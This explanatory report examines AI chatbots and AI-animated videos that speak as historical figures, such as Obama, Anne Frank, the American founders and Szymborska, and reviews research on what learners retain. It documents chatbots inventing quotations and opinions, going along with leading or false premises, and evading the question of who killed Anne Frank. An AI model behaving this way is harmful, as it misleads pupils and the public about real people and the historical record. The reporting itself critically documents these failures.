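The most detailed published test of a persona chatbot's accuracy on a single subject is of an Obama chatbot on Character.AI, a platform where users create and talk to characters. Obama, unlike the figures the other chatbots play, is alive, so he can contradict the chatbot and could be asked for his consent. Alyson Klein, who ran the test, had covered education policy for the trade newspaper Education Week throughout his presidency. *We Asked an Obama Chatbot About the President's Education Record* (Klein, 2023) prints the whole conversation, so readers can sort the chatbot's errors.

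| Subject | What the chatbot said | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the Top, a competition for federal school grants | It had been "too hands-off". After Klein objected, Obama "went too far". | Self-contradiction |
| Arne Duncan, Obama's first education secretary | He had been a teacher and had led a network of charter schools. | False fact: Duncan had run Chicago's public school system |
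| The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 | Obama opposed it and signed it with disappointment. | Invented position: he welcomed the law when he signed it |
| The Common Core standards for English and maths | Their implementation was "botched". | Invented position |
| His record as a whole | "I own my failure." | Invented feeling |

The chatbot was right that Obama opposed vouchers for private schools and thought Duncan was a good choice. But it gave the opinions of Obama's critics more often than his own. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Klein that a model will use what other people said if it doesn't have enough material to produce a plausible answer for the character. Many of the people who commented on Obama's education policy were critics.

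Some of the errors began with Klein, who admits that a few of the questions were traps. The chatbot gave reasons for Obama's opposition to the 2015 law because Klein had asked why he opposed it. When Klein then asked whether Obama had vetoed the law, the chatbot correctly said no, but added that Congress had the votes to override him, which still implied that he opposed it. Pupils can easily set the same trap by accident, since a pupil who misunderstands a law will ask a question based on that misunderstanding.

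The chatbot first argued that test scores should play no part in judging teachers. When Klein asked why Obama had supported using them, it replied, "I don't know that I ever did." It undermined this denial in the same answer by putting in quotation marks a supposed Race to the Top requirement that states count student performance as a significant factor in evaluating teachers. This is the only passage in the conversation that a researcher could check like an ordinary quotation, by comparing it with the programme's rules.

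Character.AI did not present its characters as reliable. A companion article, *Chatbots That Impersonate Famous Figures* (Klein, 2023), quotes one of the warnings on Character.AI's site: "Remember: Everything characters say is made up!" This is a stronger legal or ethical defence than the Historical Figures app's notice because it claims no accuracy at all. But it is of little use to a pupil doing homework, because some of what the characters say is true.

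### Anne Frank and the question of blame

In January 2025 the Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann tried a chatbot that played Anne Frank, the Jewish teenager who kept a diary while hiding from the Nazis in Amsterdam and died in the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp. It came from SchoolAI, a Utah company whose "Spaces" are chatbots and other AI activities that teachers share with their classes. SchoolAI staff had created this Space and featured it in a public collection.

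When Schönemann pressed the chatbot on who was responsible for Frank's death, it did not blame the Nazis. "Instead of focusing on blame," its reply read, they should remember the importance of learning from the past. It followed with a question about how understanding history could help build a more tolerant world. In *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank*, Wilkins quotes Schönemann as saying that the chatbot was "a kind of grave-robbing" and "violates every premise of Holocaust-education".

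The reply was evasive, since the record leaves no doubt about who was responsible. It also invented a position for Frank, because declining in her voice to discuss blame implies that she would have declined too.

SchoolAI replied within days. Its *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) explains that the system prompt had strict instructions to keep replies short, stay in character and focus on the lesson's theme. The company found nothing in the prompt that directly minimised historical events, but accepted that these instructions together had led to answers without essential context. It published old and new answers to the question of who killed her. The old chatbot said that she died of illness in a concentration camp, then moved on to "building a better future". The new one gave the place and approximate date of her death, and added an out-of-character note naming the Nazi regime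 as responsible for the Holocaust.

The new answer is much better, but after describing Frank's death, the chatbot added, "Despite the tragedy, I believed in the goodness of people." This echoes a famous diary passage from July 1944, about three weeks before her arrest, in which she wrote that she still believed people were good at heart. Nobody knows whether she still believed it in Bergen-Belsen. By placing the belief after the camp, the chatbot turned a genuine sentiment into an invented one. The added note did not correct this, and a pupil who looked up the diary would find a passage that seemed to confirm the chatbot's statement.

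SchoolAI also promised guidelines for figures connected with atrocities, content warnings, links to reputable sources, and an advisory board whose first task would be to decide how AI should represent real people. It defended the activity itself, arguing that teachers lead the discussion, make sure students understand it is a role-play, and can follow every conversation on a live dashboard. However, the Anne Frank Space had been open to people outside any classroom, which is how Schönemann tested it. SchoolAI acknowledged that some people had used these activities without a teacher.

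An earlier Anne Frank chatbot avoided the problem because it was meant to inform people about her. The Anne Frank House, the museum in Amsterdam, released it with Facebook on Messenger in 2017. According to The Forward's *Anne Frank House, Facebook Partner On Chat-Bot With Teenage Diarist*, it answered questions about Frank, her family, her diary and the period, and gave visitors practical information about the museum. Although news reports still described it as a way to "chat" with Anne Frank, a chatbot with this purpose does not need to guess what she would say about her own murder. It can name those responsible without stepping out of a role, though it can still get facts wrong.

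### What teachers want from these chatbots

Teachers who like these tools mostly talk about engagement. Heather Brown, who teaches at an elementary school in Rock Falls, Illinois, hated history as a pupil and did not want her own students to hate it too. *Can AI Make History Class More Fun for Students?* (Klein, 2025) describes how she used MagicSchool, an AI platform for educators, to improve an assignment in which children research a historical figure, then dress up as that person in a pretend wax museum. A chatbot helps each child choose a figure, answers questions in that person's voice, and suggests topics and sources for further research. "They still have to do the research," Brown said.

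In a demonstration, MagicSchool's chatbot played the crime novelist Agatha Christie. It told Klein, accurately, that Christie had learned about poisons while working as a pharmacy dispenser in the First World War, a detail that could easily lead a child to a good question. When Brown asked for Christie's favourite Marvel film, the chatbot stepped out of the role and said that it could not comment because the films did not exist in her lifetime. In a real lesson, the software would also have alerted the teacher that a student had gone off topic. The Historical Figures app's Fred Trump chatbot failed to give this kind of refusal. However, the demonstration did not include subtler questions about later events, which are harder for models.

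SchoolAI surveyed some of the history teachers who used its historical-figure chatbots. It reported that they valued the engagement and found the chatbots "mostly accurate", but sometimes wanted more detail and direct citations. The company gave no numbers and may not have asked teachers who had stopped using the chatbots.

Others liked the idea of these chatbots more than the available products. Pam Amendola, an English teacher in Georgia, told Klein in 2023 that a good chatbot could be a "game changer" for preparing a class to read *The Crucible*, Arthur Miller's play about the Salem witch trials. It could explain the restrictions on women's lives in Puritan Massachusetts. But she did not trust the available ones to give students accurate information. Micah Miner, who directed instructional technology for a school district near Chicago, worried about who programs them. He suggested that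 a James Madison chatbot created by a left-leaning Democrat could interpret the Constitution very differently from one created by a conservative Republican.

Miner made an exception for lessons about AI itself, and so did Klein after the Obama interview. Kaywin Cottle, who taught an AI course at a junior high school in Idaho, planned to use Character.AI to show students how fallible the technology is. Students could also practice checking claims against sources by looking for mistakes in a chatbot's answers, but they would need to study the figure first to know enough to notice the errors.

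Littman compared persona chatbots with the costumed interpreters at Colonial Williamsburg, a living-history museum in Virginia. The interpreters also make mistakes, but they know the limits of their knowledge and will usually deflect a question meant to trip them up. A chatbot, Littman said, behaves more like an improvising actor who agrees with whatever a partner suggests. If a visitor mentions the day aliens landed in Williamsburg, it will describe how frightening they were. Littman thought a chatbot would need vetting by specialists, teachers and developers to answer the way an expert interpreter does, and that this could be slow and expensive.

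### The historians' objection

The American Historical Association, the main professional body for historians in the United States, objects to the form of these conversations as well as to their mistakes. Its *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence in History Education* (2025) warns that simulated conversations with historical figures and realistic images of moments that never happened are fabrications that promote "an illusion that the past is fully knowable". A good history class instead teaches students to work with the gaps in the record.

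This objection applies to good chatbots too. If a persona answers every question smoothly, students have no reason to ask how anyone could know the answers. A persona that broke character at every gap in the historical record would be accurate but much less fun, which would weaken the teachers' argument that chatbots engage students.

The same document rejects blanket bans on AI as impractical and unenforceable, and says the technology can be useful in history teaching. It also recommends more classroom role-play in which students take the parts themselves. That seems a better use of the idea, at least for older students, because a student who has to speak as Madison must first find out what Madison thought. Younger children do the same kind of work in Brown's wax museum, where the chatbot is only one stage.

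### What the products offer in late 2026

SchoolAI still has a tool that lets a teacher type in any name and share the resulting chatbot with a class. SchoolAI's *Historic Figure Chatbot* states that the tool is "intended to be used only with deceased, historically significant individuals" and that teachers can read every conversation. The restriction is a condition of use rather than a technical barrier, and it excludes only the living and the obscure. The company does not list any historical figures as off limits, so teachers largely decide for themselves whether a class should talk to Himmler.

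*Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, by Khan, describes a new version of Khanmigo that is built into Khan Academy's practice problems and prompts students to explain their reasoning. A spokesperson told Chalkbeat (2026) that Khan Academy made the change because students "were not seeking out Khanmigo's help as much as we had ...". Khan's account doesn't mention historical figures, so it is unclear how large a role they have in the new version. Khan Academy has retired at least one other creative activity, in which students wrote stories with Khanmigo. The remaining safeguards are general. According to Khan Academy, software looks for inappropriate messages, daily limits prevent long sessions from drifting off topic, and parents and teachers can see a child's chats.

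Character.AI made the biggest change for young users, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for people under 18. Most of the students Klein had in mind would therefore lose access to its Obama chatbot if they gave their real age.

Humy.ai, which advertises more than 1,200 historical figures, may be the most ambitious current product. On its page for teachers, *Social Studies AI Platform for K-12 Teachers*, the company promises that students can open the source document for every quotation, and it presents checking the chatbot as part of the lesson. The company also says it publishes its own error rate, which is unusual in this market. Students can put up to ten figures in one conversation, and teachers have created more than 20,000 figures of their own.

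A link to a source makes a fabricated quotation much easier to catch, but it helps less with the surrounding sentences, where most of the errors in the earlier cases occurred. Humy.ai's list includes Tubman and Cleopatra, who left almost no writing of her own. The documents about such figures are mainly by other people, some of them hostile, so even a chatbot that follows its sources closely has to turn other people's descriptions into first-person speech.

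### Rules from outside the United States

In May 2026 the Alberta Teachers' Association, which represents about 50,000 Canadian teachers, adopted one of the few policies written specifically about these chatbots. It resolved that AI simulations of historical figures must have "clear labelling as nonliving entities" and that schools should use them only in an appropriate instructional context. The association's *2026 Annual Representative Assembly* (2026) also records a resolution that simulating living people requires their informed consent, which would cover an Obama chatbot. A third resolution opposes AI companions and similar products in schools altogether.

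Phil McRae, an executive officer of the association, explained in Brookings' *5 lessons from teachers on the risks of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) that the resolutions came from teachers' fears that simulated figures could mislead students and rewrite historical narratives. The resolutions are not strictly binding, though they carry weight with the provincial government. McRae admitted that the definitions need work. It is unclear, for example, whether they cover a general chatbot that a student has asked to play Napoleon.

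The labelling rule would not have helped much in the cases above. Nobody who talked to SchoolAI's Anne Frank thought she was alive. The danger was that users would mistake an invented attitude for hers, and a label warning them of this would have to appear beside the sentence that expressed it. The requirement for an instructional context is vaguer but more useful, because a teacher can then say what the chatbot left out.

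Britain's Department for Education went further in January 2026, when its safety standards for generative AI said that developers should not create products that "imply emotions, consciousness or personhood, agency or identity". Read literally, this would rule out any chatbot that speaks as Anne Frank, however accurate, but would allow one that answers questions about her.

### How widely do schools use them?

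Nobody appears to have measured how many schools use historical-figure chatbots. Humy.ai claims 90 schools, districts and universities as users, which is few compared with the many thousands of school districts in the United States alone. SchoolAI calls conversations with historical figures "a popular use case" but doesn't give a total. Journalists and people who wanted to see what Hitler would say also downloaded the Historical Figures app, so its download count is a poor measure of classroom use.

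Surveys of AI use in schools don't show what historical-figure chatbots have told students. McRae says that eight in ten Alberta teachers use AI very regularly, but mentions tasks such as planning lessons and translating texts, which teachers can do without showing students a chatbot.

Official use of historical-figure chatbots is likely to fall in the largest American districts. In September 2026, New York City blocked AI for roughly 600,000 students up to eighth grade and restricted it to specific uses in high school. Hours later, Los Angeles announced a moratorium on AI on school devices for the 2026–27 school year. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) notes that such bans may be hard to enforce because AI is already part of other classroom technology. Google's Gemini, for example, can appear when a student runs a search on a school laptop. A student who asks Gemini to answer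 as Theodore Roosevelt would get a persona chatbot without a lesson plan, a teacher's dashboard or the safeguards that SchoolAI added for Anne Frank.

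## What has AI made historical figures say in museums, broadcasting and books?

In the classroom cases, a language model wrote what the figures said. In some museum exhibits and videos, a person wrote the words and AI supplied only the face and voice. A historian can check every line of a fixed script before the public hears it, and any false line is a writer's choice or mistake. Nobody can read a chatbot's replies in advance, because the model composes each one when a user asks a question. Viewers often can't tell which kind they are watching, and sometimes outside experts can't either.

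### The Founders Museum

In June 2025 the White House opened an exhibit about the American Revolution in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building next door, with PragerU, a conservative nonprofit that makes short educational videos. NPR's *‘Founders Museum’ from White House and PragerU blurs history, AI-generated fiction* describes 82 paintings, including portraits of the 56 signers of the Declaration of Independence, and more than 40 short AI-generated videos in which historical figures tell their stories. According to The Washington Times (2025), each painting has a QR code that leads to a video or essay on the White House website. The White House also wrote to state governors and ambassadors, encouraging them to put the exhibit in capitols, schools and embassies.

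The most notorious line, in the John Adams video, is "Facts do not care about our feelings." Gizmodo's *Trump’s New History Exhibit Features Fake Quotes From AI-Generated Founding Fathers* reports that the captions read "your feelings" where the soundtrack has "our feelings". The captioned version is a catchphrase of the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro and the title of a video he made for PragerU in 2017, which WBUR's *Inside PragerU’s conservative push into American classrooms* (2026) excerpts. The resemblance is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence.

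Adams did say something similar. In 1770, defending the British soldiers who had fired on a crowd in the Boston Massacre, he told the jury that "facts are stubborn things" and that "whatever may be our wishes, our inclinations, or the dictates of our passions", they could not alter the facts and the evidence. Mackowski (2026) uses the phrase in *Facts Are Stubborn Things* to introduce Adams as a man whose "insistence on truth" was vital to the nation's founding.

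The record therefore supports the general idea but not the wording, though Adams's genuine sentence would have fitted the script just as well. The new wording changes the line's purpose. Adams was asking a jury to set aside the anger many people in Boston felt towards his clients. The soundtrack's "our feelings" preserves a little of that. "Your feelings" is a retort to an opponent, and in Shapiro's video the opponent is the political left, which he accuses of treating anyone who feels victimised as a victim. A viewer who knows the catchphrase will hear Adams taking a side in a twenty-first-century argument.

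PragerU's chief executive, Marissa Streit, has defended a stricter standard for an earlier PragerU cartoon, in which Christopher Columbus tells two children that being taken as a slave is better than being killed. Streit told NPR that it would have been "historically inaccurate" for him to condemn slavery, and that people should understand historical figures by the standards of their own era. That standard would also rule out having Adams speak like a modern podcaster. Gizmodo also points out a smaller anachronism in another video, in which Samuel Adams recalls being called a "troublemaker", a word the site dates to four decades after his death.

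The American Historical Association objected mainly to how the videos mix sources. Brendan Gillis, its director of teaching and learning, told NPR that they "weave together" words from primary sources with other commentary. Gillis said, in a remark the association repeats on its site, that it isn't always clear when the figures really said or wrote something and when it is "the work of whoever scripted them". William G. Thomas, the association's vice president for research, was more sympathetic to the aim. Thomas said many historians would support a project that brought the signers into focus, but had concerns about how this one did it.

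Streit replied that viewers should understand the portrayals as "careful interpretations", based on letters, speeches and other writings of the period. That would be a reasonable defence of a historical drama, but the videos are not presented as one. 404 Media's *White House Partners With PragerU to Make AI-Slopified Founding Fathers* quotes the notice at the end, which thanks PragerU and the Department of Education, then states that the partnership does not imply government endorsement of PragerU. The notice does not warn viewers that a writer invented some of the words.

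PragerU handles quotations more carefully in text than in video. The biography beneath the Adams video in PragerU's *Road to Liberty* (2025) quotes a letter to his wife, Abigail, about the vote for independence, which lets readers check the quotation. It puts "reportedly" before his last words, "Jefferson still survives," to show that they are less certain. But the page gives no transcript or sources for what the animated Adams says.

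Another video features Mercy Otis Warren, a writer and historian of the Revolution. Karin Wulf, a historian at Brown University, told NPR that it acknowledges the obstacles Warren faced as a woman writer, then has her say "pablum" about patriotism and liberty that is much less potent than her real words. Warren compared the new country to a "restless, vigorous, luxurious youth" who had escaped parental authority too early. She also accused her old friend John Adams of "partiality in favor of monarchic government". He answered that "History is not the Province of the Ladies", according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Mercy Otis Warren*.

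A bland script can misrepresent a person even if every sentence in it is accurate, as with the Anne Frank chatbot that would not discuss blame. Here the blandness also hides a quarrel between two of the museum's subjects. Zara Anishanslin, a historian at the University of Delaware, made a related complaint about the AI portraits that now accompany the videos online. She thinks they suggest that the founders were united in their politics, which "just isn't true". In *Trump’s Freedom 250 gives the founders an AI glow-up*, Asmelash and Brown describe a gallery in which every man wears a nearly identical blue coat, including Benjamin Franklin, who wore plain grey in France to contrast American simplicity with French pomp.

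Patriotic kitsch is much older than AI. Seth Cotlar, the historian who drew attention to the Adams line on social media, told 404 Media that most of what he absorbed as a child during the 1976 bicentennial was "pretty schlocky". The new videos add a realistic face that speaks in the first person, which makes it harder to tell which words come from historical documents and which were written for the script.

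### Who wrote the founders' lines?

Nobody has publicly taken credit for the scripts. Streit told NPR that the videos were a joint effort between a White House "team of experts", PragerU scholars and "widely referenced historical sources". That account makes the two organisations responsible for the words, but it doesn't identify a writer or establish whether anyone used a chatbot for a draft.

Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on detecting synthetic media, told 404 Media he thought the videos resembled the output of HeyGen. This program creates talking heads and uses another company's software, ElevenLabs, for their speech. When 404 Media tried HeyGen on stills of John Adams and Martha Washington, the results were fairly close to the videos, though less polished. Such software can read out any text a user supplies, which fits a scripted production,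 but a person, a language model or both could have written the text.

The catchphrase doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the script. A PragerU writer might have added it as a joke or a tribute, or a model asked to put "facts are stubborn things" into modern English might have produced it because the phrase is so common online. The captions don't help much either, since they may preserve an earlier draft, or captioning software may have guessed the more familiar wording. The available evidence best supports describing the videos as scripted by unnamed authors, with AI use certain only in the pictures and probable in the voices.

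In one of PragerU's older cartoons, two children travel back to 1852 and meet the abolitionist Frederick Douglass. Jill Simonian, PragerU's director of outreach, told WBUR that several people wrote the script, including a history teacher with a master's degree, and that they consult the original documents for every video. For Douglass, they used speeches from 1852 and 1860.

In the cartoon, when one of the children asks why the southern states are taking so long to do what is right, Douglass replies that "great streams are not easily turned" from channels worn deep over the ages. The words come from *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?*, where Douglass was taking hope from the fact that America was still young, and so easier to change than an old nation. The cartoon uses them to excuse delay. Adam Laats, a historian of education at Binghamton University, told WBUR that the episode twists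 a true fact about Douglass into a position he never held. This distortion did not require AI, and checking the quotation alone would not have caught it.

### The Freedom Trucks

A travelling museum in a truck made its first stop in North Carolina on 21 January 2026, according to *Kicking off America250* (2026) from the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS), a federal agency. It is one of six Freedom Trucks, each 53 feet long, in Freedom 250, the Trump administration's programme for the 250th anniversary of independence. PragerU's *Freedom Trucks Mobile Museum* advertises "First-of-their-kind AI portraits bringing the Founders to life", along with touchscreen games and artefacts from the Revolution. PragerU produced the content with Hillsdale College, a conservative Christian college in Michigan.

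In the official Freedom Truck exhibit, an AI-generated George Washington greets visitors from a screen made to look like a framed painting. 404 Media's *I Visited the ‘Freedom Truck’ to Meet PragerU’s AI Slop Founders* quotes him as saying "Our rights are a gift from God, not a favor from kings or courts", but Reuters' *Trump's 'Freedom Trucks' celebrate US 250th anniversary with 'gift from God' message* (2026) has "Thy rights are a gift from God". One reporter may have misheard, or the trucks may play different versions, and without a published transcript the exact wording is uncertain.

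Neither report cites a source in Washington's writings for the line. In *The Freedom Trucks are the Creation Museum of American History*, Karen Park, who taught American religious history for many years and toured a truck in Wisconsin, calls Washington's script "wholly imagined", although his real words are easy to find in archives.

The sentiment was common in Washington's time. The Declaration of Independence says people are "endowed by their Creator" with rights, a passage the Republican Bruce Westerman quoted at a congressional hearing about Freedom 250's events. Washington himself came close to the second half of the line, that rights are not a favour, in his 1790 letter to the Jewish congregation in Newport, Rhode Island. He wrote that Americans no longer spoke of toleration as if one class of people enjoyed their "inherent natural rights" by the indulgence of another. The letter gives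 less support to the first half, that rights are "a gift from God". The line is an unsourced paraphrase of a widespread belief, so it is a smaller distortion than giving Adams a modern slogan.

If Reuters heard it correctly, the word "thy" is also a problem. Washington normally addressed people as "you", and in the 1770s "thy" appeared mostly in prayer, poetry and Quaker speech. Writers use it to make a line sound old, and language models do the same when they imitate nineteenth-century dialogue.

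Critics have objected more to the emphasis of the whole exhibit than to this one sentence. Kate Carte, a historian of early America at Southern Methodist University, told Reuters that Protestants on both sides of the Revolution believed they were acting on their religious values, and that the conflict "really had nothing to do with religion". The Democratic congressman Jared Huffman called the presentation a "gauzy Christian nationalist fiction". In June, a planned visit to one Massachusetts town fell through after residents objected.

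USA Today's *Trump's Freedom 250 hits the road with museum focused on faith, civics* (2026) reports Streit as saying that the organisers deliberately included references to Judeo-Christian roots to counterbalance an approach to history that had misled Americans. Others defend the trucks as a way of reaching people who never visit a museum. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said at the launch that the country should acknowledge the "potholes" in its history, according to Carolina Journal's *Trump admin launches nationwide ‘Freedom Truck’ at NC charter school*. 404 Media's reporter disliked almost everything about the exhibit but found that it did not ignore slavery. However, its account of the poet Phillis Wheatley concentrated on her celebration of America rather than on her arrival there on a slave ship.

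Most of the known money is public. According to Reuters, the Institute of Museum and Library Services gave a $14 million grant for the trucks, and Freedom 250 added $10 million. PragerU and Hillsdale say that they received no federal funds and contributed their own resources. A notice in the truck that 404 Media visited repeats that statement and credits the federal grant. Both can be true if the grant paid for the vehicles and donors paid for the videos. But Boston 1775's *Touch-screen displays, Revolutionary War artifacts, and A.I. slop* (2026), a post on a history blog, asks where the $10 million went if neither institution received it. PragerU did not answer Reuters' questions about its financial arrangements with Freedom 250. Democratic senators wrote to the interior secretary in March about the spending and had received no reply by the end of June.

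*Taxpayer-Funded 250th Anniversary Group Pushes AI Slop to Whitewash US History* (Bader, 2026) criticised Freedom 250 for sharing the Adams video just before Independence Day in 2026. By then, historians had been objecting to the line for a year.

### A Washington that composes its own answers

The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, who lent artefacts to the Freedom Trucks, has his own AI Washington, called "George AI". He previewed it in late 2025 as part of a subscription platform called The Torch. It looks much like the Washington in the trucks but works differently, as a chatbot with an animated face. In the preview it wears a black T-shirt and sits in front of a podcast microphone.

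Beck said that it "draws ONLY from Founding-era documents and provides the sources every time", according to Rabey (2026) in *Founding Fathers change their minds, lose their fingers in AI videos*. Gizmodo's *Glenn Beck Is Giving American History the Grokipedia Treatment* quotes him describing its answers as "verified, factual, memorized, first source truth".

The preview shows how an answer can move away from its sources in a few seconds. Mediaite's *Glenn Beck Posts Utterly Bizarre Sit-Down Interview With George Washington AI Bot* transcribes the start of the chatbot's answer to a question about the state of the country. The chatbot began, "If I may speak plainly", and had started to explain that the greatest danger to the republic was neither foreign arms nor political faction when Beck interrupted. The New Republic's *The Reason Why Glenn Beck Made a Weird AI George Washington* describes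 what came next. Beck asked the chatbot to "dumb it down a little bit". It offered 29 documented points, and Beck told it to "just speak in today's language". It then said that America's problems were moral rather than political, and that the country had "drifted from the virtues that make liberty possible".

Washington did care about public virtue, so the theme has some basis. But once the chatbot has turned 29 points into a short modern speech, a listener can't match its sentences to any document. The chatbot also draws on much more than Washington's papers. Beck says its collection includes thousands of sermons from churches the founders attended. The chatbot could therefore give a preacher's opinion in Washington's voice and still cite a genuine document from the period.

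Rabey reports that Beck's AI Washington approves of the American alliance with Israel and of the war the two countries launched against Iran. The real Washington warned in his Farewell Address of 1796 against "permanent alliances with any portion of the foreign world". The address allows temporary alliances in emergencies, so historians could disagree about how to apply it today. But Washington had no view of either country's modern government, so the endorsement of the war is invented, however many founding-era texts the software contains.

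It is unclear how much of this the model wrote, because Beck chose the questions, gave the style instructions and decided which exchanges to publish. Marks, who writes a history newsletter, argues that Beck's Washington was built to give Beck the answers he wanted, though this is hard to prove from edited clips. A person who asks a model for several answers and broadcasts the one he likes has some of a scriptwriter's control, but can still present the result as Washington's independent opinion.

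A video can also credit a dead person with ideas without giving him a speech. In September 2026 Rabey described a clip posted by President Trump. In it, Trump walks with George Washington through the planned White House ballroom and thanks him for "some of your brilliant ideas" about it. Few viewers will take this literally. Free video tools have made such clips easy to produce. People used OpenAI's Sora, for example, to make clips of Martin Luther King Jr.

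### Szymborska on the radio

In October 2024, OFF Radio Kraków, a small online station belonging to Polish public radio, introduced three AI-generated presenters, weeks after parting with its human hosts. One of them "interviewed" Wisława Szymborska, the Polish poet who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Literature, about the 2024 prize, which went to the South Korean novelist Han Kang. Szymborska died in 2012, so whatever the synthetic voice said about the award was invented.

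The station did not pretend that the poet was speaking. Michał Rusinek, Szymborska's former secretary and the head of her foundation, told the Polish broadcaster TVN that he had agreed to the use of her name, and that she had a sense of humour and would have liked the idea. Rusinek knew her well, so his guess about her reaction is better informed than a stranger's, but his consent to the broadcast doesn't make the opinions in it hers.

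It is unclear how much of her part came straight from a model and how much the station's staff edited. The broadcast probably belongs between the founders' scripts and Beck's chatbot.

Much of the anger was about the treatment of living people, the station's former hosts. One of them, Mateusz Demski, published an open letter against replacing people with machines, and thousands signed it. The station's head, Marcin Pulit, denied that the hosts had lost their jobs because of AI and said the reason was that the station had almost no listeners. The experiment was supposed to last up to three months, but Pulit ended it after about a week, saying the station had already learned enough.

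### Invented quotations in a book about truth

Radio listeners knew they were hearing a simulation, but readers of a nonfiction book have no such warning. In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on truth. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reports more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the sections the newspaper reviewed. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, and said so in the acknowledgements. He called the errors an accident and took responsibility.

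The people Rosenbaum misquoted were able to identify the errors. The technology journalist Kara Swisher had "never said" the lines about AI as a mirror that the book credited to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations attributed to her book were not in it and also got her science wrong. A quotation from Meredith Broussard of New York University was genuine but came from a radio interview, not the book that Rosenbaum cited. Lee McIntyre, a philosopher at Boston University, recognised the first half of his quotation but not the second, which he thought someone might fairly say about his work "without the quotation marks".

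The animated Adams blurs the distinction McIntyre drew between a fair paraphrase and a quotation. McIntyre could draw it only because he was alive to be asked. The author and his publisher had missed the errors, which appeared in a book with a foreword by the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and endorsements from prominent journalists. If the same sentences had been attributed to dead philosophers, somebody would have had to search their complete works to find the problem. Well-documented cases of AI inventing quotations from the dead in published books are hard to find, but that is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because the easiest check, asking the person quoted, is impossible.

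AI can also lead people to reject real quotations. The American Spectator's *‘Claude Missed It’* describes a toast that Washington and his officers made in New York in 1783, after the last British ship had left: "May America be an Asylum to the persecuted of the earth!" When a *New Yorker* writer mentioned it, the blogger Curtis Yarvin called it a "high effort forgery". His evidence was a screenshot of Claude saying that it could not find historical evidence for the statement.

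## What does this do to people's understanding of history?

AI-fabricated statements could lead people to believe particular falsehoods, misjudge a historical figure or period, or stop trusting genuine records. The evidence for false beliefs is considerable but indirect, because it comes from memory experiments with trivia, films and photographs. There is one direct experiment on misjudgement. Talking to an AI trained on old text changed people's opinion of the past, but it weakened a common illusion instead of creating one. There seems to be only anecdotal evidence that people lose trust in genuine records.

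### What learners get from AI figures

Few researchers have tested AI-generated historical figures on learners, and most of them measured interest rather than knowledge. In *Conversations for Learning* (2025), Shanghvi, Thakare and colleagues had 52 pupils in grades 6 to 8 talk to chatbots playing Gandhi, Einstein, Benjamin Franklin, Leonardo da Vinci and the ancient Indian thinker Chanakya. The published analysis covers only one pupil, whose questions to Franklin moved from which books he wrote to his views on slavery. The study had no comparison group and did not test what the pupils learned. The pupils had also read about each figure beforehand, which may explain the good questions just as well as the chatbots do.

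That pupil asked the Gandhi chatbot why he chose to fight for freedom. It replied, "Ah, my young friend!" and described the fight as a journey in "the heart and spirit of every human being". Shanghvi and colleagues call the answer historically accurate, but they cite no source in which Gandhi says this.

Most visitors to a Danish museum walked past its mannequins of nineteenth-century strikers without stopping. *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (2025) describes a pilot in which ten people tested a chatbot that spoke for the mannequins. The tests confirmed the designers' worries about accuracy. According to *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), the chatbot often strayed from its instructions, yet visitors and staff liked it better the less the designers restricted it. If that preference is common, a chatbot's popularity is weak evidence of its accuracy.

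The best comparison of enjoyment with knowledge is *Mirroring the Past* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026). It showed 36 young adults two AI-animated videos about the Wubeiling culture, which existed more than 3,000 years ago in what is now Shenzhen. In one video the narrator was a kind of ancestor with the viewer's own face and voice, and in the other it was a stranger. Viewers felt closer to the culture when they saw their own face, with a median rating of 4 against 2, and became more absorbed in the story. But they scored lower on a quiz straight afterwards, and one of them said, "I remember the visuals, but I don't remember what it actually talked about." The average score was 56.4 against 63.5, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to moderate.

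Both narrators were AI-generated and followed a script based on archaeologists' research, so the study can't show whether an AI figure teaches less than a book or a teacher. Meta-analyses cited in *AI avatars in education* suggest that lessons with on-screen teaching characters usually work better than lessons without them. The study supports a narrower claim, that a more absorbing character can distract people from what it is telling them.

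Enjoyment and quiz scores don't measure source criticism, the habit of asking who produced a piece of evidence and why. Some early evidence on this habit comes from a pilot study by the Digital Inquiry Group, which began at Stanford University and develops history lessons based on documents. The group asked students to evaluate a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. Wineburg and Ziv (2025), in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, quote one student who wrote approvingly that "It gave a detailed response" and another who said that the answer touched on everything you could think of to ask.

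Wineburg and Ziv don't report how many students took part or how many noticed that the sources were missing. The answer also did not come from a persona chatbot. The pilot can't show that chatbots cause the problem, since young people were already struggling to evaluate websites in a 2016 study. But a persona may make source criticism harder. Historians check a document's author and date before they read it closely. A pupil who tries this with a Lincoln chatbot will see Lincoln named as the author of text a model has just written. However, Wineburg and Ziv say that a few hours of teaching can get students to pay more attention to where information comes from.

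### Why false statements stick

Repetition makes a statement seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), Henderson, Simons and Barr had British adults sort plausible but obscure trivia statements by topic. Half of the statements were false. The participants then rated the truth of some of these statements, mixed with new ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. They did this immediately and again after a day, a week and a month, with different statements each time. Among the 567 people in the analysis, repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The gap shrank over time but remained after a month.

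*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) found that statements seemed truer to people the more often they saw them, up to 27 times. The usual effect is modest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated an effect of 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for a likely shortage of published studies with weak results. Repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable.

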